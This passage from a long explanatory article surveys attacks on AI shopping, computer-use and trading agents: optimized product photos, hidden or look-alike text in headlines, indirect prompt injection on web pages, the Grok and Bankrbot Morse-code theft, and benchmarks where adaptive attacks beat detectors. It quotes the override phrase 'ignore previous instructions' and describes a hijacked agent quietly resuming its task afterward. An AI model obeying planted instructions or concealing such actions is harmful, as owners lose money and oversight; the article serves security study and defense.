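Qian and Kang tested that idea. Their attack, PriceBlind, assumes a merchant who can upload a product photo but can't change the shop's code or anyone else's listing. They built 200 scenarios in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with a cheap item at $10 to $50 and an expensive one at $200 to $2,000. The agent's task was to buy the cheaper one. The attack's loss function has two parts. One pushes the surrogate models toward outputting the click coordinates of the expensive item. The other pulls the encoding of that item's photo toward the average encoding of 500 cheap items such as pens and plastic containers, so that the photo no longer fits the high price printed next to it. With either part alone, the attack succeeded less than 50 percent of the time.

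When the attacker had access to the weights, the full attack made the agents Mobile-Agent-v2 and AppAgent choose the expensive item in 82 and 79 percent of scenarios, respectively. Without an attack, each chose it 4 percent of the time, and random noise of the same strength raised this to only 7 percent for Mobile-Agent-v2. Qian and Kang inspected transcripts of successful attacks and found that the agent often acknowledged the price but still called the item good value. In about a quarter of those transcripts, it mistook the neighboring product's price for the target's.

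For closed models, they prepared the photos on two open surrogates. GPT-4o chose the expensive item 41 percent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 39 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35 percent, compared with 2 percent without an attack. With only one surrogate, the rate for GPT-4o was 13 to 16 percent, so using both made a large difference. But these model versions date from mid-2024, and all three companies have released several generations since. Each model also answered only once, by giving a click position on a screenshot, and never reached a cart or payment page. And because there were only two products, a model that had lost track of the prices would pick the expensive one about half the time. The results for closed models therefore don't show whether the photo steered the agent or only confused it.

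The attacker also needed the screenshot, or at least a stable page template, to know which coordinates to target. A real merchant knows roughly what Amazon's results page looks like but can't choose which competitors appear next to the photo.

Qian and Kang compared their attack with cruder ones. A visible "Best Deal" label on the photo made GPT-4o choose the expensive item 19 percent of the time, and an advertising pop-up did so 22 percent of the time. The optimized attack worked roughly twice as often as the pop-up, so $p_1 - p_0$ in the economic argument about thieves is about 20 percentage points. That would justify a few minutes of computing for a seller with a good margin. But a "Best Deal" label is free and is ordinary advertising, so most sellers would presumably start there.

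The owner's instructions also affected how often the attack worked. In a supplementary check, it succeeded 68 percent of the time when the owner told the agent to buy strictly under $50, and 95 percent of the time when the owner asked for the best deal as soon as possible. A vague request leaves more of the decision to how the model interprets the image.

Defenses that try to repair the model's vision helped only partly. On Mobile-Agent-v2, compressing the image lowered the attack's success rate from 82 to 72 percent, and two specially trained versions of the vision component lowered it to 58 and 53 percent. Qian and Kang's Verify-then-Act defense did far better, lowering it to 12 percent, or to 9 percent when combined with one of the specially trained versions. In this defense, a separate component checks the constraint, such as the price, against the page before the agent may click. They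 tested this on the open agent, where the attacker knew the weights, and not on the closed models.

Without an attack, the verification step lowered the agent's accuracy from 96 to 87 percent under the strongest combination. If every mistake did equal harm, the defense would be worth having only when at least one purchase in nine faced an attack. But wrongly declining to buy a $20 item does less harm than mistakenly buying a $500 one. Even so, if a shop's sellers were all honest, the company behind the agent would have a reason to switch the check off. Qian and Kang designed the attack for an agent without this check, and they acknowledge that an attacker could target the software that reads the price.

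How the agent reads the page matters at least as much. Many agents receive the page's underlying text alongside or instead of a screenshot. In a preliminary comparison, PriceBlind succeeded 82 percent of the time when the agent had only screenshots, 52 percent when it also had the text, and 13 percent when it had only the text. An agent that trades through a broker's MCP connection typically receives prices and positions as text and numbers, so an altered photograph can't reach it unless it also browses.

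### Where the effect gets lost

Even when a model produces the output an attacker wants, the attack succeeds only if the parser accepts that output and the resulting action works. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks failed at each stage. They placed an optimized patch of 700 by 500 pixels on web pages that an agent would visit while doing a harmless job on a computer. The patch was meant to make the agent open a terminal and run a command, such as one that copies the user's private login key into a folder. They tested every combination of 15 such goals, two kinds of page, four harmless jobs and five open models, for a total of 600 runs.

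On average, the model wrote the attacker's target text in 84.5 percent of runs, the parser recognized the intended action in 47.0 percent, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3 percent. Results varied widely between agents. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the target text every time but never carried out the attack, because it clicked in the wrong places or drifted off the task. The attack took full effect in 55.8 percent of runs with Qwen3.5-4B. In one successful run, the agent executed the attacker's command and then went back to installing the program its user had asked for, so the user would have found the job done.

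Liu and colleagues tested their patches under conditions that favored the attacker. They optimized each patch on the same model they attacked, allowed a perturbation budget of about 32/255, and chose harmless tasks that already involved opening a terminal. The patch also had to sit exactly where it had been during optimization. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 tries there but failed in all 96 tries at eight nearby positions, so a page that loads one extra banner could break such an attack.

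*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the loss came from how attackers had set up the search for an image, so the loss is weak evidence that agents are hard to steer with pictures. A browser agent usually gets a numbered list of the things it can click, and its answer might be a sentence that ends in "Click [21]". If the page loads in a different order, number 21 is another product, and an attacker who has optimized the photo to produce "21" promotes a competitor.

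WebMirage changes two things. During optimization, it repeatedly rebuilds the page with the altered photo in different positions and among different competitors, updating the target to the product's new number each time. It also analyzes the agent's code to identify which parts of the answer the parser uses, and optimizes only those. In the example, the parser uses only the action and the number. Skipping the rest reduced the text to optimize by 87 percent on average.

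Han and colleagues tested this on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services. They replaced one listing's image inside their own browser, with a budget of 16/255, and used only tasks in which the agent, without an attack, succeeded and chose a different listing. An agent framework called SeeAct, running on five open models, selected the attacker's listing in 90.0 percent of runs and went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9 percent. Once the agent had picked the wrong listing, it almost never changed its choice. Most of the few runs that stopped did so because of a loading error, a pop-up or a login page. This suggests that an owner needs a person or separate software to confirm the agent's choice, because the agent's later steps do not catch its earlier mistakes.

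Smaller pictures weakened the attack, as expected from the linear sum. Its completion rate fell to roughly 70 percent on home-service sites, where thumbnails are small and owners ask for qualities a photo can't show, such as experience in a babysitter.

The same experiments show how much an attack's success rate depends on where researchers measure it. Qian and Kang mention an earlier attack, Chameleon, with a reported success rate of up to 84.5 percent. When Han and colleagues adapted it to their agents and counted only clicks that the browser executed, it averaged 17.4 percent. A plain-language instruction added to the text of the attacker's listing succeeded only 5 to 10 percent of the time. This is some evidence against the view that thieves don't need optimized attacks, but Han and colleagues used one fixed template, and a real attacker would rewrite an instruction that kept failing.

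The attacker in this study had access to the model's weights and the agent's code. WebMirage also transferred to models not used in the optimization, but the 86.9 percent figure comes from attacks on models whose weights were known, using versions of the pages included in the optimization.

### Altered headlines and market data

Trading agents read text and numbers, so those are the inputs an attacker would tamper with. An early study, *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), applied to market data the kind of attack others had used on images. It describes a small pattern of changes, computed in advance, that an attacker could add to a live data stream to control what a trading program did. The pattern also worked on data and prediction models that the attacker had not used to prepare it. But the attacker had to be able to alter the data on its way to the victim, and someone who can do that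 has simpler ways to attack.

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) applied the attack to headlines, using two tricks that leave the headline looking the same to a person. One replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, so that the program no longer recognizes which stock the headline is about. The other adds the words "losses and layoffs" in a part of the web page's code that browsers don't display. Neither trick needs a gradient, which fits the conclusions of the 2022 study Apruzzese led on what real attackers do.

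Rizvani and colleagues' trading system combined a price forecast with a sentiment score from FinBERT, a small language model specialized in finance. It traded ten large US stocks in a 14-month simulation on historical data, starting with $1 million, and gained 19.2 percent without an attack. The attacker could tamper with the headlines about one stock on one day, and the researchers tried every combination of stock and day that had news.

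The altered letters made FinBERT's system fail to identify the company in 99 percent of headlines, and the hidden words reversed the sentiment in 66 percent. The final return fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with the letters and 3.2 with the hidden words. In the worst single case, Tesla on February 28, 2024, it fell by 17.7 points, or $177,000. This is the difference in return over the whole 14 months, although the paper's summary describes it as a loss in annual returns.

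That worst case probably reflects the trading system more than the attack. Both tricks produced exactly the same loss on the same day, which suggests that each changed the same trade, and everything the system did afterward depended on the cash it then had. Altering Nvidia's headlines one day later raised the return by 4.6 points. If one decision can change the yearly result this much, a missed headline or a server failure would also hurt the system. Isolating the attack's effect would require a comparison with runs in which headlines go missing at random, but the published tests compare only with an untouched run. The average losses are a better guide, though they don't earn the attacker anything directly. To profit, someone would have to trade against the victim without knowing in advance whether the tampering will help or hurt.

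Results varied widely between models. With altered letters, OpenAI's o3 matched 88 percent of headlines to the right company, because it detected the foreign characters and corrected them. GPT-5 matched 50 percent and GPT-4o-mini 14 percent. Hidden words reversed the sentiment in 40 percent of cases with o3, 43 percent with GPT-5 and 86 percent with o3 Pro, so a more expensive model was not always harder to fool. OpenAI has since replaced all of these as its leading models. The two finance models besides FinBERT were among the easiest to fool. One of them, FinLLaMA, also earned the most when nobody was attacking, which gives a trading firm a reason to keep using it.

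Unlike the altered photographs, both tricks have simple remedies in ordinary code. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that restored every Cyrillic letter they had substituted, in under a tenth of a second per headline. The remedy is incomplete, because another attacker could write "Goog|e" with a vertical bar, and a filter that turned every bar into a letter would damage legitimate headlines. Many systems lack even these simple defenses. Of four popular tools for collecting web pages, only one removed the hidden text and none converted look-alike letters by default. Anyone who can edit a news headline could also publish a false one in plain letters, which no filter of this kind would catch.

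### The missing experiment

The studies differ most in what they gave the attacker and in what they were willing to call a success.

| Study | What the attacker had | What counted as success | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | The whole image, and open surrogates only | A description similar to that of another picture | Closed and open, from 2026 or shortly before |
| Qian and Kang | One product photo and the page layout; the weights in the open-model tests | One click on the more expensive of two items | Two open agents, three closed models from 2024 |
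| Liu and colleagues | The weights and an exact position on the page | A changed file, setting or service on the computer | Five open models |
| Han and colleagues | One listing photo, the weights and the agent's code | A completed purchase, booking or choice of provider | Five open models in the full-length runs |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Control of one day's headlines about one stock | A lower return after 14 months | FinBERT and nine others, including GPT-5 |

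The strongest evidence about closed models concerns descriptions and judgments, while the strongest evidence about purchases comes from open models whose weights the attacker had. We therefore can't multiply the 80 percent of images that transfer by the 87 percent of attacks that end in a purchase and conclude that about 70 percent would do both. The 80 percent came from pictures that filled the model's entire view, with a generous budget and no particular action required. A thumbnail that has to beat its neighbors on a closed model could do far worse. Success rates of 2 percent and 40 percent would both fit the published results.

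A direct test would give a publicly available agent, running on a current closed model, a funded test account and an ordinary request such as "buy a coffee machine under $50". The attacker would upload one optimized photo to a working shop, without access to the model's weights or knowledge of which products will appear beside it. An attempt would count only if the order for the attacker's product went through. The same agent should also be tested with the original photo, a photo with a "Best Deal" label and a listing with an instruction in plain words, to show whether the optimization adds anything. For a trading agent, the test would use a practice account and a news page with one altered item, and an attempt would count only if an order was filled in the direction the attacker chose. Neither test needs secret access, since Han and colleagues have already built the shopping half for open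 models and anyone with a subscription could supply the closed agent.

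## Instructions planted in text and the thefts they have caused

On May 4, 2026, someone stole crypto tokens worth at least $150,000 from a wallet by posting a message in Morse code on a social network. The thief didn't have the wallet's keys or any model's weights. Prompt injection, which makes such thefts possible, works because of how a language model takes in text.

### Why a model can take a stranger's sentence for an order

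Web programmers met a related problem in the 1990s. A site would insert a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. The lasting fix was to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Nobody has found an equivalent inside a language model, which receives the owner's words, the web page and the markers separating them as one sequence of tokens.

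From this sequence the network computes a probability for each possible continuation:

$$P(\text{next action} \mid \text{owner's request},\ \text{page text})$$

The text on a page has to affect what the agent does, or the agent could not use anything it read. Training can make a sentence on a page unlikely to cause a payment, but it can't guarantee this for every sentence somebody might write.

A rule against following instructions in web pages or emails would not work either. An owner who tells an agent to pay the invoice in the inbox wants it to take the amount and account number from someone else's email. Installation guides and checkout pages are mostly instructions, and an agent that ignored them could not install or buy anything. So the agent has to judge which instructions serve the owner's purpose, and a thief can write instructions that appear to serve it.

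Several of the texts that Nasr and colleagues found by automated search present the attacker's step as part of the user's task. One describes the attacker's steps as a validation that the system requires before continuing. Another cites a supposed company policy that anyone who reschedules a meeting must also delete a certain file. A defense called prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, did little against these texts because the model was still working on the request and took the attacker's step as part of it. Against models that developers had trained to resist injections, the automated attacker mostly imitated the style of system-level instructions.

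### From a web page to a payment

An attacker can plant an instruction in anything an agent reads, including a product review, an email or the agent's own stored notes, from which it can take effect in a later session. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a scam that includes every step from a web page to a payment.

The scammer built a site that looks like documentation for a Python package and filled it with search keywords, so that an agent trying to install the package or fix an error might find it. On the page, the scammer attributes the error to a missing developer license and offers one for $3, with a payment link. This claim appears in a block of structured data meant for search engines, and again in text placed far outside the visible part of the screen. An agent's software extracts the off-screen text along with the rest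 of the page. If the model accepts the explanation, it calls its payment tool as a step in the job. The site also takes cryptocurrency and displays a fake license key after a transfer, so the agent could report to its owner that it had solved the problem.

The visible page offers people the same payment options, so this is also an ordinary scam on programmers. The lie about the license probably matters as much as the instruction to buy one.

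The way software converts a page affects how likely a model is to obey instructions planted in it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages with planted instructions. The trials covered four ways of presenting a page, with an average of 100 trials per combination of model and presentation. With plain extracted text, some of the smaller models complied up to 8 percent of the time. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Plain text removes the signs that a sentence came from a comment or an invisible block, so an agent has less reason to suspect it.

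### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who tag it on the social network X. Bankr runs an agent called Bankrbot, which takes orders in plain English, including from posts on X, and carries them out from the user's crypto wallet. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Most accounts are controlled by one person with a password, but Grok writes its posts in reply to strangers, so anyone who could get it to post a particular sentence had some control of the wallet.

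The wallet also held a Bankr Club Membership, a token that let the wallet do more, including make large transfers. The attacker posted a message on X in Morse code, possibly with other formatting tricks. Grok replied publicly with an English translation that tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send DRB, a small cryptocurrency. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the account that owned the wallet and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

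According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer. BeInCrypto valued the tokens at about $174,000 at the time, and CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. The thief may have received less, because selling 3 billion units of a small token at once would presumably have lowered its price.

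Accounts differ on where the membership token came from. BeInCrypto writes that the attacker sent it to Grok's wallet to unlock transfers, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also says that the attacker reportedly sent it. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it already there. If the attacker did send it, a stranger could raise a wallet's privileges without the owner's consent, which is a flaw in Bankr's permissions unrelated to language models. Blockchains record such transfers publicly, so it should be possible to check which account is right.

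Whether Grok was fooled depends on the wording of the original post, which the attacker deleted. According to the database entry, the user allegedly asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot. If so, Grok did what the user asked, and any user may ask for a translation. Bankrbot made the more serious mistake by accepting the name on the post as proof that the wallet's owner had approved the payment. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of relay, but Bankr's programmers left the block out when they rewrote the software. They have since restored it in a stronger form and added a switch that lets account owners turn off orders from X replies. CryptoSlate argues that a spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have stopped the transfer or reduced the loss.

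0xDeployer said that 80 percent of the money had come back. At BeInCrypto's valuation, about $35,000 was still missing. Some reports described this as an informal reward for finding the flaw, but the DRB Task Force, a group in the token's community, called it theft and said that the attacker offered to return the 80 percent only after members had obtained his personal details. Most of the money came back because people could find or persuade the thief, which an owner can't count on.

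Bankr had a second loss later that month. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that somebody had accessed 14 wallets and that Bankr promised to reimburse their owners. Bankr told them to scan their devices for malware and create new seed phrases, the lists of words that generate a wallet's keys. That advice suits people whose keys may have leaked, but a new seed phrase wouldn't stop an agent from obeying the wrong posts. The investigation was still going on, so the advice doesn't establish the cause, but it makes the second breach weak evidence of another prompt injection.

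### Thefts with and without a fooled model

Freysa was a public contest to trick an AI agent into releasing money. In November 2024 its creators gave the agent control of a prize fund, instructed it never to release the money, and charged people a rising fee for each message they sent to change its decision. After 481 failed attempts, a player told the agent that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, then offered to donate $100. The agent called the function to accept the donation and paid out the whole fund, about $47,000. This was not theft, because the players had agreed to the rules, but it showed that ordinary sentences could defeat a direct instruction never to pay, given enough tries.

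The AIXBT theft looks similar but probably had a different cause. In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrencies on X, sent about $106,000 in ether to a stranger. Its maintainers said that an intruder had got into the agent's control panel and queued two replies that triggered the transfers. By their account, the intruder relied on access to the control panel and did not deceive the model.

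The largest case is also the hardest to classify. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Sham interviews, for example, are a long-established way to get at a company's staff and their computers. "Hijacking" could mean prompt injection, in which planted text misled the tool, or it could mean that intruders used the tool with stolen access.

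Crypto thefts that don't involve fooling an agent take far larger sums than the Grok wallet held. In May 2026, the month of the Grok theft, the Gravity Bridge service lost an estimated $5.4 million, about 30 times as much as the Grok theft, probably through a compromised private key, according to Halborn's *month in review top defi hacks of may 2026* (2026). The difference fits the view that thieves favor familiar methods, but it also reflects how little money agents held at the time.

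### What scans of the live web have found

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches by hand or in groups and found 9,676 pages with planted instructions, or about 8 in every million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

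Very few of these instructions were meant to get money. The most common wording, with 3,504 copies, was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Thousands more were meant to keep AI companies from copying a site's content or to expose automated visitors. About 1,000 promoted a product or other content, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. The researchers' list of objectives has no category for stealing payments. Site operators themselves planted four-fifths of the instructions in the Common Crawl data, often in parts of a page that people never see.

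In April 2026 Google reported similar results from its own search of Common Crawl. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems stay away, and the few attempts to steal data were crude. But the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many. Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work.

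These searches are biased toward crude attacks because they start from stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A sentence claiming that a license costs $3 need not contain any of these phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, so a scan of it would not have found the Morse code post.

Security companies that looked more closely at suspicious sites have found instructions telling agents to pay. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes 12 live cases. Four try to make an agent buy a subscription, make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes or transfer $5,000 through PayPal. Another page carried 24 injection attempts meant to get a fraudulent advertisement past an automated ad reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed reviewer.

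Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post for the security company Forcepoint, lists two more attempts to obtain payments. One is the same $5,000 PayPal page. Sewani takes its exact amount and step-by-step directions as a sign that it is a working attack. It could also be a joke or an experiment, since the link names a PayPal account and would lead investigators to whoever received the money.

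The lists also overlap on the running-shoe site in Unit 42's report. Zscaler traced its license scam to a GitHub account whose ten repositories link to similar sites, including that one. Together the three companies describe seven attempts to make an agent pay, but these come from at most five separate operations.

None of the three reports documents a payment by a real owner's agent. Zscaler came closest when it found that the scammer's crypto address had received money, but those payments were larger than the $3 license, and Zscaler suggests that the scammer may have used the address in earlier attacks. The scans show that people are trying this kind of attack, but not whether anyone besides the Grok attacker has made money from it.

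### How often models obey

Zscaler also tested the scam on an agent it had built that could browse and pay. It gave the agent no spending limit, told it to operate independently, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older versions of Meta's Llama. If agents in everyday use paid at the same rate, the scammer would need about 2,200 agent visits to earn $1,000. That is a poor return, but the site costs almost nothing to run and a $3 charge is unlikely to attract a complaint.

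Customers who talk directly to an AI agent inside a bank may also attack it. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 31 mock financial workflows, such as approving loans and settling payments, with databases that the agent could change. Each workflow had three to five weak points modeled on real regulatory violations, 107 in all. The researchers attacked every weak point with eight techniques, including false claims of authority, emotional appeals and encoded text. They counted an attack as successful only if it triggered the violation, which they checked in the database rather than in the agent's replies.

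Attack success rates ranged from 6.7 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0 percent against Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with GPT-5-Mini at 27 percent. For three of the ten models, attacks succeeded most often in insurance, including 65 percent of the time against Qwen3-Max, perhaps because deciding on a claim involves more discretion than following a payment rule. Encoded text, the approach used on Grok, worked 47 percent of the time on ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 0.9 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

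An attacker can try more than one technique. At least one of the eight worked on 26 percent of the weak points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 86 percent with Qwen3-Max. If the techniques had succeeded independently, Haiku's figure would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.067)^8 \approx 43\%$$

The actual figure is much lower, so the successful attacks were concentrated on certain weak points, while others resisted every attack. A bank that found and fixed its weakest workflows could therefore gain more than the average rate suggests. Yang and colleagues still consider 20 percent unacceptable in finance. Their attacks were also set in advance, so a person who adapted to the agent's answers would probably do better.

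Nasr and colleagues measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are adapted to the defense. On AgentDojo, a standard set of mock office, banking and travel tasks, fixed attacks succeeded about 1 percent of the time against prompt sandwiching and against spotlighting, which marks different parts of the input to help the model tell them apart. Their search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time.

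The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A single person would presumably have succeeded less often, but attackers can share what works.

| Test | Where the attack text came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
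| Khodayari and colleagues | Instructions of the kind found on the web, in a summarizing task | At most 8 percent compliance |
| Zscaler | One live payment scam | 4 of 26 models paid |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed attacks by specialists, varied by a model | 6.7 to 50 percent, depending on the model |
| Nasr and colleagues | Search that adapts to the defense | Above 90 percent against most defenses |

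The tasks and models differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But the gap between 1 and 95 percent on the same AgentDojo tasks suggests that the attacker's effort accounts for much of the difference. The low compliance with text found on the web mostly reflects attackers who have not tried very hard. The search attack, however, received feedback after each attempt, including the detectors' confidence scores, which a thief attacking somebody else's agent would not see.

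Laboratories report lower attack success rates for complete products. In November 2025, Anthropic said that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1 percent of the time against its browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, and that this was still a meaningful risk. That result is a year old, and both the models and the attackers have improved since. A 1 percent rate would also pose a much smaller risk for an agent that reads ten pages a day from familiar shops than for one that reads thousands of strangers' posts.

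### Counting the losses

The public records can't show how common these thefts are. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, keeps a list of more than 2,300 crypto hacks with the amount lost and the method, such as a leaked private key. The list is a useful model for recording thefts, but it covers only crypto, and a $3 purchase would never appear on it. Incident databases depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Grok theft is based on two articles, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* is an AI-written summary.

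A better count would come from the companies that process the payments. They would need to flag which payments an agent started, record how many the owner later disputed, and keep the text that the agent had read beforehand. Without that text, an investigator can't tell a planted instruction from a stolen password or a mistake by the model. The total number of agent payments matters as much as the number of thefts, because ten thefts among a thousand payments would be far more alarming than ten among a billion.

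Even a count of zero would be informative. If investigators examined $n$ independent payments and found no theft by injection, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so a million clean payments would put it under 3 in a million. Payments are not fully independent, since one well-placed text can reach many agents in the same hour, and the companies would have to publish results by month and by model to reveal such bursts. Stripe and PayPal could answer a smaller question from the records they already have: whether anyone ever paid through the links that Unit 42 published.

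## Whether false information works better than false instructions

In information injection, the attacker only posts a false claim, and the agent follows its owner's instructions by acting on it. Unlike an adversarial example, a false headline needs no optimization. It takes a minute to write and may fool the agent's owner too.

### The October 2026 benchmark

Wang and Saxena designed their benchmark to compare false information with false instructions. They ran their small GPT-4o-mini agent on past market data for 15 US stocks and recorded about 10,000 decisions.

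The researchers wrote 62 short posts. Twenty-five cover five techniques for misleading the agent. The other 37 imitate seven kinds of event that move prices: corporate actions such as takeovers; insider dealing and executive departures; regulatory decisions; earnings and analyst reports; unusual options trading; economic news; and vaguer talk about a company's prospects. The published results cover 22 of these 37.

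| Technique | What the attacker posts | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A report of a dramatic event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| Fake indicators | A panel of invented technical readings | 64.8% |
| Several fake sources | One conclusion, attributed to three sources | 61.6% |
| Selective evidence | A few favorable points and nothing else | 52.5% |
| Sentiment | A claim that opinion has turned against the company | 50.7% |
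| Instructions, for comparison | Claims of authority, orders to ignore the trading policy and the like | 13.8% |

On average, false information changed 62 percent of decisions and false instructions changed 14 percent. One of the four kinds of instruction told the agent to misuse its tools, but this agent had no tools. Excluding that kind, false instructions changed 16 percent of decisions.

Two posts of about 30 words each changed the decision on every stock in all ten runs. One reported the chief executive's arrest in a drug trafficking investigation, and the other the finance chief's resignation after admitting to inflated revenue. Neither post named the company, and adding the name made no difference.

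The kind of event mattered too. Invented regulatory news changed 67 percent of decisions, while vague talk about a company's rise or decline changed 26 percent. When an invented event changed the decision, the agent moved in the attacker's intended direction 87 percent of the time.

The benchmark counts any change in the decision as a success, so trivial changes could have counted. But 95 percent of successful attempts changed the action itself, and the rest changed the order size by at least 67 shares. Wang and Saxena also repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack and saw no changes, so randomness doesn't explain the results.

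The number of decisions overstates how much the benchmark covers. The main test used one market day, and the test of invented events used the next trading day. Repeated runs of a model with little randomness are nearly identical, so the evidence for the two strongest posts is 15 successes on 15 stocks, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 78 to 100 percent. That is still a strong result, but the average of 62 percent is less certain because the rate ranged from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon, and another day could have produced a different mix of rates.

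### Whether the instructions had a fair chance

The instructions in the benchmark were crude. Wang and Saxena didn't adapt them to the defense, which is how Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate of planted instructions from about 1 percent to more than 95 percent. Wang and Saxena didn't optimize the false posts either, but a simple false claim seems to need less tuning than a simple instruction.

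The layout may also have favored false information over instructions. In the main test, each attack text came after the ordinary news, under a marker that flagged it as adversarial. A model trained to distrust instructions from strangers could react more strongly to that marker when the text below it is an instruction. In a later test, Wang and Saxena put false posts at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had ignored all the false posts under the marker, changed 46 percent of its decisions. There is no matching test for instructions, so the 14 percent figure for them may be too low.

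The categories also overlap, since one post counted as false information instructs the agent to consider only the evidence the post lists. The agent could only trade, so the benchmark can't measure the effect of the instructions thieves care about most, such as one to transfer money to their own account.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no advantage for false news. They tested a system modeled on a trading firm, with GPT-4.1 models as the analysts, researchers, trader and risk manager. The tests covered four stocks and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026, and the attacker controlled a tenth of the items that one analyst read. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the final decision to the one the attacker wanted. False news succeeded 22 percent of the time when the attacker wanted a sale and 19 percent when the attacker wanted a purchase,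 compared with 30 and 24 percent for instructions in social media posts.

Those differences are small enough to be chance. But in a second experiment, with four simpler arrangements of agents, instructions worked better than false news in all eight comparisons on GPT-4.1 and in four of eight on Alibaba's Qwen3. The false news went to the news analyst and the instructions to the social media analyst, so part of the difference may come from which agent received the attack.

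So lies have no general advantage over orders, except that defenses against strangers' orders don't stop them.

### Wording and the agent's position

Wang and Saxena also reworded some posts without changing the claim. Removing either the apparent source ("federal investigators") or the sign of urgency ("BREAKING") from the report of the arrest lowered its success rate from 100 percent to zero. Adding "unconfirmed reports suggest" cut the rate by 60 to 80 percent. They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility and not to evidence.

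This test was small, though. They tried each wording five times on a single stock. Even if the five runs were fully independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 45\%$$

It is also reasonable to give less weight to a claim with no source.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a different pattern in small open models that read news and estimate the probability of an event, such as a company's insolvency. One false article moved 56 percent of the targeted forecasts across the 50 percent line. Naming a major news agency instead of an obscure website as the publisher made almost no difference. Wang and Saxena removed words from the claim itself, so the results may differ because models weigh a claim's wording and ignore its publisher's name. An attacker can easily add whichever of the two helps.

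Lu and Zhang also ran a control that the benchmark lacks, adding five balanced articles on the same topic. These alone moved between 17 and 32 percent of forecasts across the line. Some of the benchmark's 62 percent may likewise come from adding any relevant text, but probably not most of it, because the agent usually moved the way the attacker intended.

In Wang and Saxena's review of trading designs, newer models sold a company's shares after reading an unsourced headline that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was investigating it. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. Yet in the benchmark, an SEC investigation was one of the least effective invented events, at 29 percent.

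The most likely explanation is that the agents had different holdings. Each agent in the review held 300 shares, while the benchmark's agent started with none and often had nothing to sell. For the same reason, false reports of strong earnings changed 71 percent of the benchmark agent's decisions, while false reports of weak earnings changed 22 percent. False facts worked both when the agent was about to do nothing and when it was about to buy, but fake indicators succeeded 91 percent of the time when it was about to do nothing and 12 percent when it was about to buy, because the real indicators in its context already supported buying.

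Once the benchmark's agent owned a stock, no attack changed its decision, but only because it had already decided to sell, whether at a profit or a loss. Few customers would want such an agent, so the review is a better guide for people who hold shares for more than a day. It suggests that false bad news is a serious risk for them.

### Larger models and the 2013 tweet

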